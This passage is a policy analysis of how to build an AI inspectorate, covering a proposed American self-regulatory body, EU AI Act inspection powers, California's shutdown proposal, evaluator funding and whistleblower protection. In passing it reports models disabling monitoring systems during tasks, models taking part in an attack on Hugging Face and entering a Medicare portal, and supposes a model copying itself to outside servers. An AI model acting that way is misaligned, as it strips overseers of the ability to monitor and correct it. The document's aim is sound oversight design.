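Thomas's board would have two or three more independent governors than industry governors. FINRA's board, for comparison, has 12 public and 10 industry governors. Member companies would jointly elect the industry governors, so that no company owned a seat. A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose candidates for the independent seats. Each candidate would need separate majorities of the industry governors and the sitting independent governors. The supervising agency could veto a successful candidate but would not have to confirm anyone. Since a new board has no sitting governors, the law would name the first independent governors or create a committee that included civil society to select them.

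Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, longer than a presidential term. Only the board itself could remove one of them.

The double majority is meant to produce independent governors whom the industry respects. But it also lets the industry governors block any candidate they consider too strict, so the independent majority could end up made up of people the industry is comfortable with.

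#### Rules, enforcement and appeals

The SRO's technical staff would draft the rules and the board would approve them, but no rule could take effect until the supervising agency also approved it. American constitutional law requires this step under the private nondelegation doctrine, which bars a private body from making binding rules without government approval.

Thomas expects the firms to write only the minimum that the law demands. He would let the agency request a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the SRO's answer is inadequate. This combines the powers of two existing regulators. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the electricity industry's SRO to propose a standard but cannot impose consequences for a poor one. The SEC can add to, delete or cancel the rules of the SROs it supervises. To stop a politicised agency from taking over the drafting,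 the law would limit the subjects on which it could edit rules, and courts could review its decisions.

Enforcement staff, separate from the people who design the tests, would examine a developer's work from the selection of training data to monitoring after release. Even a model meant only for a company's own staff would have to pass safety tests before they could use it. Most disputes would end in a settlement that fixed the problem. A company that lost a formal case could appeal to the SRO's board, then the supervising agency, and finally a federal court. The agency could also enforce the rules directly, which would give the SRO a reason to act first.

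#### The choice of supervising agency

Thomas rejects the SEC as the supervisor because it lacks the technical knowledge and security clearances to judge cyber or biological threats. He would take CAISI's testing and coordination work out of the standards institute and build a new supervisory agency around it, still within the Department of Commerce. He concedes that the department traditionally promotes industry, but argues that any agency's stance will now follow the party in power, wherever it sits. That doesn't fully answer the concern that led Congress to break up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, which was that its duties to promote and regulate nuclear power conflicted. The Department of Commerce would have the same conflict under a president of either party.

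Thomas also concedes that Congress could give an ordinary regulator the SRO's main advantages, such as high pay, industry funding and faster rulemaking. He thinks it never does in practice, though it has repeatedly given them to SROs. He is right about the advantages taken together, but some ordinary regulators have individual ones. The NRC recovers most of its budget from fees, and American bank regulators set pay outside the ordinary civil-service scale.

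### Objections to the SRO, and Thomas's answers

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept that a body like FINRA could be reasonable, but they think an AI regulator's success depends on five matters that the early proposals had left open: independence, access and talent, national security, legitimacy, and measurement. Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi advised the National Institute of Standards and Technology on AI.

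They worry about independence because industry would pay for its own evaluation. They compare this with the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 crisis. A majority of public governors may not be enough, since they can develop conflicts of interest over time. Thomas addresses part of this problem by proposing to fund the SRO through a levy on providers of computing power, which would dilute the leverage of any single developer. But Google both sells computing power and develops models, and the levy would also pay the staff who write the rules. Nguyen and colleagues want no money from AI companies to influence the standards.

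Thomas has the stronger answer on access. Nguyen and colleagues object that evaluators today see only what companies choose to show them, one release at a time. Thomas's proposed law would make membership compulsory for any company with a model trained using at least 10^26 operations, and would also let examiners inspect models that the company never released. Until Congress passed such a law, participation would be voluntary, and companies could still choose what to show. In the meantime, the contracts that Nguyen and colleagues suggest would be useful. They would tie several years of funding to several years of access, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either.

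The inspectorate would face a national security problem that FINRA never had in examining stockbrokers. If a tester found a new way to attack a power grid, a foreign army would want that information. The body would also have access to unreleased models from every leading developer, which would make it a prime target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues want three levels of disclosure from the start: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details. Thomas would exclude foreign companies from membership, partly because their staff could not get security clearances, but he doesn't explain how the SRO would protect or classify its findings.

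Thomas says less about legitimacy. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that allied governments would accept an American industry body as the judge of international standards, or that the public would trust one that ignored jobs and privacy. They would reserve seats for allies and public interest groups. Thomas's board would deal with catastrophic risks, and foreign companies would have to follow its rules without a vote. He does support an eventual arrangement in which countries recognise each other's tests.

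Measurement is also poor, and no board structure can make tests of AI models reliable. Because models change so quickly, Nguyen and colleagues would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single version. Thomas's examiners would check those too, but his system still relies on tests that a model must pass before use.

Nguyen and colleagues would also divide the work among several organisations. Neutral funders would pay to define "safe" and "tested", industry would pay for shared testing tools, and public interest institutions would do the evaluations. This protects the standards better than Thomas's single SRO would, but it makes it less clear who would order a company to stop.

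### The state of the American plans

The SRO plan seems to have stalled. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported in the summer that officials had circulated a draft order to create such a body, but it had not moved forward. Instead, on 29 September the White House signed a one-page voluntary accord with six technology companies. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its main parts: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to review the audits. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

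The administration and the companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the end of 2026 for hiring the auditor and setting up the internal team. The board committees should meet by the end of January 2027. Each company will hire its own auditor, and the government has announced no penalty for missing a deadline.

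A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, may recommend something stronger. It must report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so its report is due in February 2027. The task force has also told developers to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

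Congress has several bills before it but has passed none. The most complete is the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 and which went to two House committees. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), the bill would put an under secretary in the Department of Commerce in charge instead of an SRO. The under secretary would write rules, assess incident reports and license private organisations to do much of the checking of the largest developers.

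The more modest AI Security and Innovation Act would give CAISI's existing work a basis in law, raise its authorised funding to $20 million, and require a study of whether to move it out of the standards institute. The House science committee considered and amended the bill in June. A larger draft, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million, but Transformer reported that a clause overriding state laws had left it with almost no chance of passing. Its sponsors have since pursued parts of it separately, including the FRONTIER Act.

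The elections of November 2026 gave Democrats a majority in both chambers from January 2027. Bills not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Legal 500's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) expects Senator Maria Cantwell to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. She favours enforceable federal safety standards, independent audits before release and compulsory incident reporting. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump can veto them. Legal 500 gives bipartisan bills such as the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act a better chance than partisan proposals, and thinks hearings are more likely than a comprehensive law. Democrats also disagree on legal form. Some want standards from the existing institute, while others want federal charters for AI companies like those of banks.

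### Which protections survive political pressure

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) without giving a cause, about four years before his term ended. The NRC has been the standard American example of an independent safety regulator since 1975. After the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, according to Thomas, the president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. A fixed term therefore no longer guarantees that the leader of an American agency will serve it in full.

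CAISI had even less protection because no law defines its role. In April 2026 the White House removed its chosen head, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, his former employer. In May the Department of Commerce deleted a web page about some of CAISI's testing agreements, and in June its published assessments stopped.

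Burns's case also shows how the two threats differ. A rule against hiring from AI companies, meant to prevent capture, would have excluded him too. But his removal did not make CAISI's decisions more independent of industry. According to Transformer, business leaders were among those competing to influence the decision to restrict Anthropic's models.

The table compares four protections against the three kinds of interference in the United States.

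| Protection | Dismissal of commissioners | Removal of a director | Halt to publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | Fails after *Slaughter* | Doubtful if the director leads a federal agency | No direct effect |
| Own budget | No direct effect | No direct effect | No direct effect, but makes it harder to punish an agency with cuts |
| Statutory duties | Survive, and bind the successor | Survive, and bind the successor | Strong if the law sets a duty to publish and a deadline |
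| Non-government board | Strong if the government neither appoints nor removes its members | Strong if the board chooses the director | Strong if the board controls publication |

Statutory duties are the simplest protection to add. If the law had required CAISI to publish each assessment within a fixed period, such as 60 days, with exceptions for dangerous details, officials would have needed a legal ground to block publication. Someone would still have to enforce the duty, in court or through congressional hearings, and a president could still appoint a director who writes weak assessments.

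A non-government board offers more protection, which is Thomas's main argument for an SRO after *Slaughter*. But his design still gives the president indirect influence. The supervising agency, which the president controls, could keep seats empty by vetoing one independent candidate after another. It would also approve the SRO's budget, though a legal minimum for the levy would limit how much it could cut. A safer rule would allow only a few vetoes per seat, require written reasons for each, and let the sitting governor stay until a successor took over.

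The courts might also refuse to treat the board as private. Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees company auditors, as a private non-profit corporation whose members the SEC appoints. But in 2010 the Supreme Court treated it as part of the government and struck down the rule that protected its members from dismissal. Thomas's governors would be less closely tied to the government, since no official would appoint them after the first round. They would still enforce binding law, though, so a challenge seems likely.

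*Slaughter* interprets the US Constitution and has no force elsewhere. In Britain or Australia, a law that let ministers dismiss the regulator's head only for serious misconduct or incapacity would bind them until parliament changed it. Australia has not yet published its draft law, so the draft can still include a fixed term, a duty to publish and a separate budget.

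## Giving inspectors access and the power to act

The law that sets up an inspectorate has to settle what its officials may see and what they may order a company to do. Officials need to read the logs to know when to shut down a model, and without the power to give orders they can only ask for improvements.

### Six kinds of access

The table runs from the least to the most intrusive kind of access.

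| Access | Question it settles | Risk it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | What did the company promise and decide? | Trade secrets leak; staff write with the inspector in mind |
| Logs | What did the models and the staff do, and when? | Officials see customers' private data |
| Private interviews | Do the people who did the work agree with the official account? | Managers retaliate; staff reveal more than the inspector needs |
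| Presence at meetings | How do managers weigh a risk against a launch date? | The real discussion moves elsewhere |
| Tests on unreleased models | Is the model dangerous before anyone outside relies on it? | The model does harm during the test; rivals learn what it can do |
| Direct access to model weights | Does the model have abilities that ordinary tests miss? | A thief who copies the weights has the whole model |

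A company writes its risk reports for readers, and its lawyers may edit them. Most logs are generated automatically, so they are harder to edit later. But the company decides what to log and how long to keep it, and its models can interfere with monitoring. OpenAI has disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring systems during a task, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Interviews help inspectors notice gaps in the logs. They have to be private, because an engineer is unlikely to contradict her manager in front of a company lawyer.

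An inspector who attends a meeting hears reasons that aren't recorded in the minutes. But if she sits silently through a bad decision, she will find it awkward to criticise it afterwards.

Tests on unreleased models need an isolated environment at least as secure as the company's own, since the attack on Hugging Face began in a test. With access to the weights, a specialist can also retrain the model briefly to bring out hidden abilities, or study its internal computations. She needs much less access to check that the model in use is the one the company tested. Company staff can, while she watches, compute the file's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anything in the file does.

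An inspectorate should have the right to all six kinds of access, but its staff should use the least intrusive kind that answers the question.

### The EU's powers, article by article

Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act set out the Commission's main powers over companies that provide general-purpose models. Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents that the Act requires a provider to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance, which is broad enough to include logs. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect or misleading answers. The company can choose who replies, including its lawyers, and the article gives officials no right to question an engineer.

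Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the information from the company is not enough to assess compliance, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can request access to the model.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what access evaluators can have. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Evaluators can get access to a model's weights and the machines that host it, and can inspect and change the system's state while it runs. Their access can match that of the provider's own employees. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators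 are doing, so that the provider cannot learn the tests and prepare for them.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and legal representation in the EU. That clause omits Article 55, which contains the duties on testing, incidents and security. The Commission can demand measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, or make a company's own commitments binding.

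Under Article 101, the Commission can fine companies for breaching the Act, giving misleading answers or refusing access. Before imposing a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It has five years from the breach to impose the fine, although each new investigative step restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time in court.

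In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission act with only initial evidence of an infringement and before it opens formal proceedings, for instance by keeping a model off the market. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention such interim measures, so a company might argue that the Commission gave itself a power that the Act does not contain.

#### Entry to premises

None of these provisions lets an official enter a company's offices. However, in July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, added Article 75a, which allows the AI Office to conduct "all necessary remote or on-site inspections", according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*. But the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* shows that the Office can use the new powers only for its tasks under Article 75(1), which concern AI systems, the products built on models.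 According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), those tasks cover systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and systems within very large online platforms and search engines.

Officials could therefore probably enter an office to check ChatGPT but not to check the model behind it. The same records may concern both, and a company could dispute officials' use of what they found. The power also applies only within the EU, and OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco.

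#### Models used only inside the company

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, given in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Act's preamble also excludes models used for purely internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. Once a model is on the market, the Office can examine how it was developed, because Article 55 covers risks that arise during development. The Office probably has no authority over a model that the company never intends to release, such as the one that entered the Medicare portal, unless its use affects people's rights or the EU market.

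The same Act grants broader powers over tests of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Companies sometimes run these tests in real conditions before release. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that member states must let their authorities carry out unannounced on-site inspections of them, but the Act contains no equivalent power for frontier models.

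### The powers of nuclear inspectors and bank examiners

Inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation get their powers from the Energy Act 2013. An inspector can enter a site at any reasonable time, or at any time if she believes the situation may be dangerous. She can take samples, copy documents, and order the operator to leave part of the site undisturbed. She can require anyone with relevant information to answer questions and sign a declaration that the answers are true. The interviewee may bring one person of his choice, and the inspector decides who else is in the room. Prosecutors cannot use his answers against him.

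American law lets an examiner of national banks investigate all of a bank's affairs and question its officers and agents under oath, even without suspecting a breach. Banks can also give their supervisors legally privileged documents without losing the privilege against anyone else, which removes one reason to withhold them.

Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners do not have to show that a product is on the market. The AI Office has extensive technical access by comparison, but it cannot make a model provider's staff talk to it, and it cannot enter the provider's offices to check a model.

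Physical entry matters less at an AI developer than at a reactor, because inspectors can read most of the evidence remotely. It is still useful when officials suspect that a company is withholding or deleting records, and it lets them study model weights without moving them. A right to interview staff in private would probably add more to the EU's powers than a right of entry, because officials cannot request records they don't know exist.

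### Why sanctions need steps

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite explained why regulators seldom use a drastic sanction when it is the only one they have. Closing a firm hurts its workers and customers and is out of proportion to most breaches, so politicians and courts resist it. The firm knows this and has little to fear from committing an ordinary breach.

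Suppose a shutdown would cost a developer $1 billion, but the regulator would order one for 1 in 10,000 late incident reports. The expected penalty for a late report is then $100,000. If the regulator instead fined developers $5 million for half of late reports, the expected penalty would be $2.5 million, 25 times as much.

Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a pyramid of sanctions. Officials begin at the base with persuasion, which should settle most cases. If a firm doesn't cooperate, they move up through warnings, civil penalties and criminal penalties to suspending and finally revoking its licence. They move back down once it cooperates. The threat of losing its licence gives the firm a reason to cooperate early.

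For a frontier developer, the steps might be:

1. a written finding with a deadline;
2. daily fines for late or incomplete records;
3. an order to repair a particular safeguard;
4. a restriction on one use, such as letting agents browse the internet;
5. a pause in training or internal use;
6. a full shutdown.

The EU already has several of these steps. The Commission's preference for dialogue suits the base of the pyramid, but talks will persuade only companies that expect the Commission to take stronger action if the talks fail.

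An enforcement pyramid works best when inspectors and developers deal with each other repeatedly and the early failures are small. If a model is copying itself to outside servers, officials cannot begin with a warning letter. The law should let them go straight to a pause or shutdown when serious harm is imminent.

### California's proposed shutdown power

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly. In September 2026 he ordered officials and outside experts to reconsider the idea, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reported. Their recommendations, released in November, need legislation to take effect, but governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to pursue "real shutdown authority", according to CalMatters.

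UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a proposal to let state officials order a company to halt a model if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans would lose control of it. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it pending a full review. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what had happened.

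Regulators in other fields can already issue orders that apply before a court has reviewed them. When a British safety inspector prohibits a dangerous activity, the ban stays in force during an appeal unless a tribunal suspends it. American bank regulators can issue temporary orders that take effect immediately, and a bank then has ten days to ask a federal court to set one aside. Waiting for a court could allow irreversible harm, which is worse than the business a firm would lose from a mistaken order. But mistakenly shutting down a widely used model would also hurt hospitals and businesses that depend on it, so California's law should require the court to hear a challenge within days.

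If Ayres and Braithwaite are right, California would rarely use this power. The Medicare breach, for example, would probably not have qualified as an imminent catastrophe. The least-restrictive rule gives officials some intermediate options, such as cutting off an agent's internet access, but only in an emergency.

The other recommendations matter more for ordinary breaches. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists enforceable baseline standards and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. Companies would also have to report critical incidents within 48 hours, down from 15 days, according to CalMatters. The state would need moderate penalties, such as daily fines, to enforce these duties.

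The inspectorate would also need evidence. Under the proposals, licensed private organisations would assess models continually and send unredacted findings to the state. In an emergency, officials should not have to wait for a private assessor, so they need their own right to demand logs. SB 53 does not give them that right.

Companies would also have to show that they can shut down their models. They can shut down models on their own servers, but not a model whose weights someone has stolen or published.

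### Protecting staff who talk to outsiders

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Balesni and Korbak linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators. Both had worked on investigating the Hugging Face attack, for which OpenAI gave limited access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. He says the company told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations,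 according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes how the dismissals followed a search for a leak. On 1 September The Information had reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI suspected the three of passing design secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher whom METR had hired for the Hugging Face investigation. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to him to disappear. Greenblatt denies leaking to The Information, and the three deny sharing any confidential information outside OpenAI. Wang, whose case was different, says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email, and that she had asked the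 company to remove that access almost a year earlier.

OpenAI says its investigation found the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself. According to The Hans India, the company later referred to a "pattern of misconduct" but published no details. No independent body appears to have examined the dispute. Balesni has said he hopes the cause was only a badly run investigation.

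Even if OpenAI is right, the dismissals may discourage other staff from talking to evaluators. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to do so, and he wants companies to write clear rules for these contacts. Anthropic is giving METR staff access similar to its employees' but concedes that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see (CNBC, 2026).

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers staff who report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, so it would probably not cover a conversation with METR. California's experts recommend extending the protection to contractors and former employees, but that would not cover conversations with evaluators unless the law also named evaluators as recipients.

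An inspectorate's founding law should let a developer's staff speak to inspectors, and to evaluators the inspectorate appoints, without telling their employer. The inspectorate should run its own secure channel so that nobody has to use a private phone. If a company dismisses someone who has used the channel, it should have to give written reasons and prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. It could still dismiss an employee who gave secrets to a rival or a newspaper.

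The protection should cover technical secrets that bear on safety. Anthropic's agreement with METR excludes its models' architectures (their internal designs) because of the risk of leaks. Yet the three OpenAI researchers warned that new architectures could make models harder to understand and control. Public inspectors would need to see these designs, under stricter security than ordinary evaluators have.

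### Keeping the developers' secrets

The risk of spying that Nguyen and colleagues saw in an American SRO applies to any inspectorate with full access, especially if it keeps copies of model weights. In April 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American national banks, told Congress of a serious breach in which intruders had accessed officials' emails, some containing highly sensitive information about banks' finances. Some large banks reportedly then sent the regulator less information electronically, so a security failure can also reduce an inspectorate's access.

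The companies have their own security weaknesses. American authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October 2026 and accused him of hiding a recording device in a television in an executive meeting room, according to ABP Live's *Saudi National Arrested For Planting Recording Device At OpenAI San Francisco Office*. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data.

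The safest way to examine weights is to leave them on the developer's machines and bring the inspectors there, so that the inspectorate has no copy to lose. But the company controls the equipment and may be able to watch the tests. The EU's power to have logging switched off addresses that problem but weakens security, because without a record nobody can later tell whether an evaluator, or someone who stole her password, copied the weights. A better rule would keep the log but store it with the inspectorate, where the company could not read it.

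Security clearances, which require the state to vet a person's background, reduce the risk of hiring a spy. They can take months and may exclude foreign specialists, so an inspectorate should require them only for staff who handle model weights, unreleased designs or serious vulnerabilities. When the Commission consulted on its draft access rules, CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, asked for better protection of models' integrity and security. The final regulation requires outside experts to maintain security protocols but does not mention clearances.

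Limits on copying protect secrets even if vetting fails. Inspectors can leave with their findings but not the raw material. Frontier models' weights are very large files, so capping how much data can leave the test machines makes them slow to steal. Separate teams and passwords for each developer would prevent one stolen account from exposing every developer's secrets. California already restricts access to reports on the internal use of models in a similar way. Only officials with a specific need to know may read them, according to the text of SB 53 published by Counsel Stack.

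Secrets can also leak through legal proceedings. A company that the Commission intends to fine can have outside lawyers and experts read unredacted documents in the case file, including documents that another developer supplied. These lawyers and experts must sign confidentiality terms, and the Commission can withhold a document in exceptional cases. Inspectors should therefore put a technical secret in the file only if they need it to prove the breach.

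## Funding inspection and appointing private auditors

A right to read a developer's logs is of little use without paid staff to read them. Private auditors may do part of the work, but someone has to hire them. Every such arrangement determines who pays for an inspection, who chooses the inspector and who can end the relationship, and these need not be the same party. American nuclear operators pay for their own inspections, but they cannot choose their inspectors and can end the inspections only by giving up their licences. A developer that hires an outside evaluator usually pays the evaluator, chooses it and can end the relationship.

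### Appropriations, fees and levies

CAISI and AISI get most of their money from government budgets. AI developers don't control this money, and elected politicians have to justify spending it. But a government can cut the budget after an unwelcome finding, and the budget doesn't grow automatically with the industry. Annual funding can also stop for reasons unrelated to inspection. During the 43-day US government shutdown in autumn 2025, many agencies that depended on annual appropriations sent staff home, while bank regulators funded by fees kept working.

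The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shows how a regulator can charge firms without depending on their goodwill. Since 1990, Congress has required it to recover all or most of its budget from the companies it regulates. The owner of each operating reactor pays about $5 million a year in fixed fees, plus roughly $300 for every hour NRC staff spend on its inspections and applications. Congress still decides how much the commission may spend, so an operator who resents an inspection cannot punish the commission by withholding money. Fees do give the industry a reason to want a smaller regulator, and it supported a law signed in January 2019 that capped the annual fee per reactor.

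Drug companies have more influence over what their fees buy. Under a 1992 law that Congress must renew every five years, they pay the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new medicines, and the FDA commits to deadlines that it negotiates with the industry before each renewal. A full application now costs more than $4 million, and fees cover roughly two-thirds of the FDA's spending on drug reviews. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that medicines approved shortly before a deadline were more likely than those approved at other times to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed the analysis, and the researchers corrected some of their data but stood by the conclusion. The same risk could arise in AI, where a developer racing its rivals would gladly pay for a guaranteed answer within 30 days. An inspectorate can set itself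 deadlines, but it should not negotiate them with the firms as part of its funding.

A levy on computing power, which Thomas proposes for his SRO, would spread the cost more widely. If providers sold $100 billion of computing for AI in a year, a levy of 0.1% would raise $100 million, more than AISI's annual budget. The income would grow with the industry. The law would have to cover developers that use their own chips, since they may never buy computing. Some customers who train nothing dangerous would also pay, but at 0.1% the charge would hardly matter. The levy would depend on accurate figures for computing use, but inspectors need those figures anyway to check which models exceed the legal thresholds.

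A government starting from nothing will probably need an appropriation for the first year or two, because a levy takes time to set up. After that, a levy with a minimum rate written into law looks safer than annual budgets or fees negotiated with the firms.

### The banks that could choose their regulator

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised American savings banks, or thrifts, from 1989 to 2011. Its funding came from fees that rose with the size of each bank. A bank that disliked the OTS could change its charter, or operating licence, and a different agency would then supervise it and collect the fees. Banks could also switch to the OTS, as Countrywide, one of the largest mortgage lenders, did in March 2007 when it left the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency.

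Washington Mutual, the biggest thrift, supplied 12% to 15% of the revenue of the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), according to the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011). Between 2004 and 2008, OTS examiners recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies there. Their superiors did not make the bank fix them, and resisted when the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation pressed for a harsher rating. Washington Mutual's collapse in September 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history. Congress voted in 2010 to abolish the OTS.

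The examiners in this case had found the problems, so more inspectors or better access would not have helped much. It is harder to show that fees caused the leniency, because the heads of the OTS also believed in light regulation and other bank regulators made serious mistakes before the crisis. But the comparison with the NRC suggests that firms' freedom to switch regulators did more damage than the fees. Reactor operators pay almost the whole cost of their regulator and cannot switch to another.

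If an inspectorate charged ten frontier developers equal fees, each would supply 10% of the inspectorate's income, not far below Washington Mutual's share of its regulator's income. A levy on computing would reduce this dependence. The law should also assign each developer to one inspectorate and prevent it from switching by moving its headquarters or reorganising its subsidiaries. American states cannot fully prevent such switching on their own, but each can apply its rules to any developer that does business in the state.

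### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should choose and pay private auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required plants with a high potential to pollute to commission yearly environmental audits. Each plant chose and paid its auditor and could replace it the following year. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system for two years and left the rest in the old one.

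The new system changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, a procedure known as back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if the back-checks showed that their readings were accurate.

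Audit reports under the old system were mostly false. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied with the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference came from the incentives rather than the auditors' skills or character.

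Average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations under the new system compared with the old one, where a standard deviation measures how much emissions typically vary between plants. This modest improvement came mostly from the worst polluters. Because the lottery made the two groups of plants comparable, the experiment is much stronger evidence than the history of a single regulator such as the OTS. But the reforms were introduced together, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much random assignment would have achieved without, for instance, back-checks. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment for its audits.

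### The finances of today's AI evaluators

Unlike the Gujarat auditors, some AI evaluators take no fees. METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, refused payment from OpenAI for the work. Donations provide most of its funding, including $17 million received in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme. That one-off sum is about a fifth of AISI's annual budget. METR had only a few dozen staff in 2025, and there is no sign of a large evaluation industry beyond it. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin strongly supports compulsory evaluation but concedes that there are too few qualified evaluators to audit every developer in depth.

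METR still relied on OpenAI for about $400,000 of free credits, which it used to run OpenAI's models in its investigation, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR did the analysis with a model from the same family as those that had taken part in the attack. A non-profit could hardly pay that much for every investigation, but if developers provide the credits, they can limit the size of an investigation by offering fewer.

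Evaluators can depend on developers for access even when they don't depend on them for fees. In October 2026, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that evaluators were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that the developers would keep working with them, according to CalMatters. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said she had heard the same from evaluators, and wondered what they left out of their reports to protect their access. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, which quotes her, describes an idea from Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, for companies and governments to fund a common pool that would pay evaluators. Anthropic has endorsed the idea.

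A pool would not remove the pressure that Saurous described, since METR already works without fees from OpenAI. OpenAI decided whether to admit METR and what to show it, and could refuse next time. In an open letter reported by Jefferson Public Radio, more than 200 researchers and evaluators asked developers to admit several evaluation groups, give them the same access as the company's own safety staff and leave them full control over what they publish. If several groups examine the same model, one that omits a serious finding risks embarrassment when another publishes it. But the developers would still choose the groups unless a law took that choice away.

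### What carries over to a handful of developers

Central payment would work as well for ten developers as for 473 plants. The inspectorate would use the levy to pay auditors and cover their computing costs, so auditors would not need free credits from the company they examine.

Random assignment would achieve less. With ten developers and perhaps five capable auditors, an auditor would soon meet the same developer again and could guess when. Conflicts of interest would rule out some pairs and could leave a developer with only one eligible auditor. Officials could instead assign auditors for fixed terms of about three years. Developers could then no longer reward friendly auditors with another contract, a practice that was probably the main fault of Gujarat's old system. A fixed term would also give auditors time to learn how a company's software and teams work, which is harder to learn than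 chimney testing.

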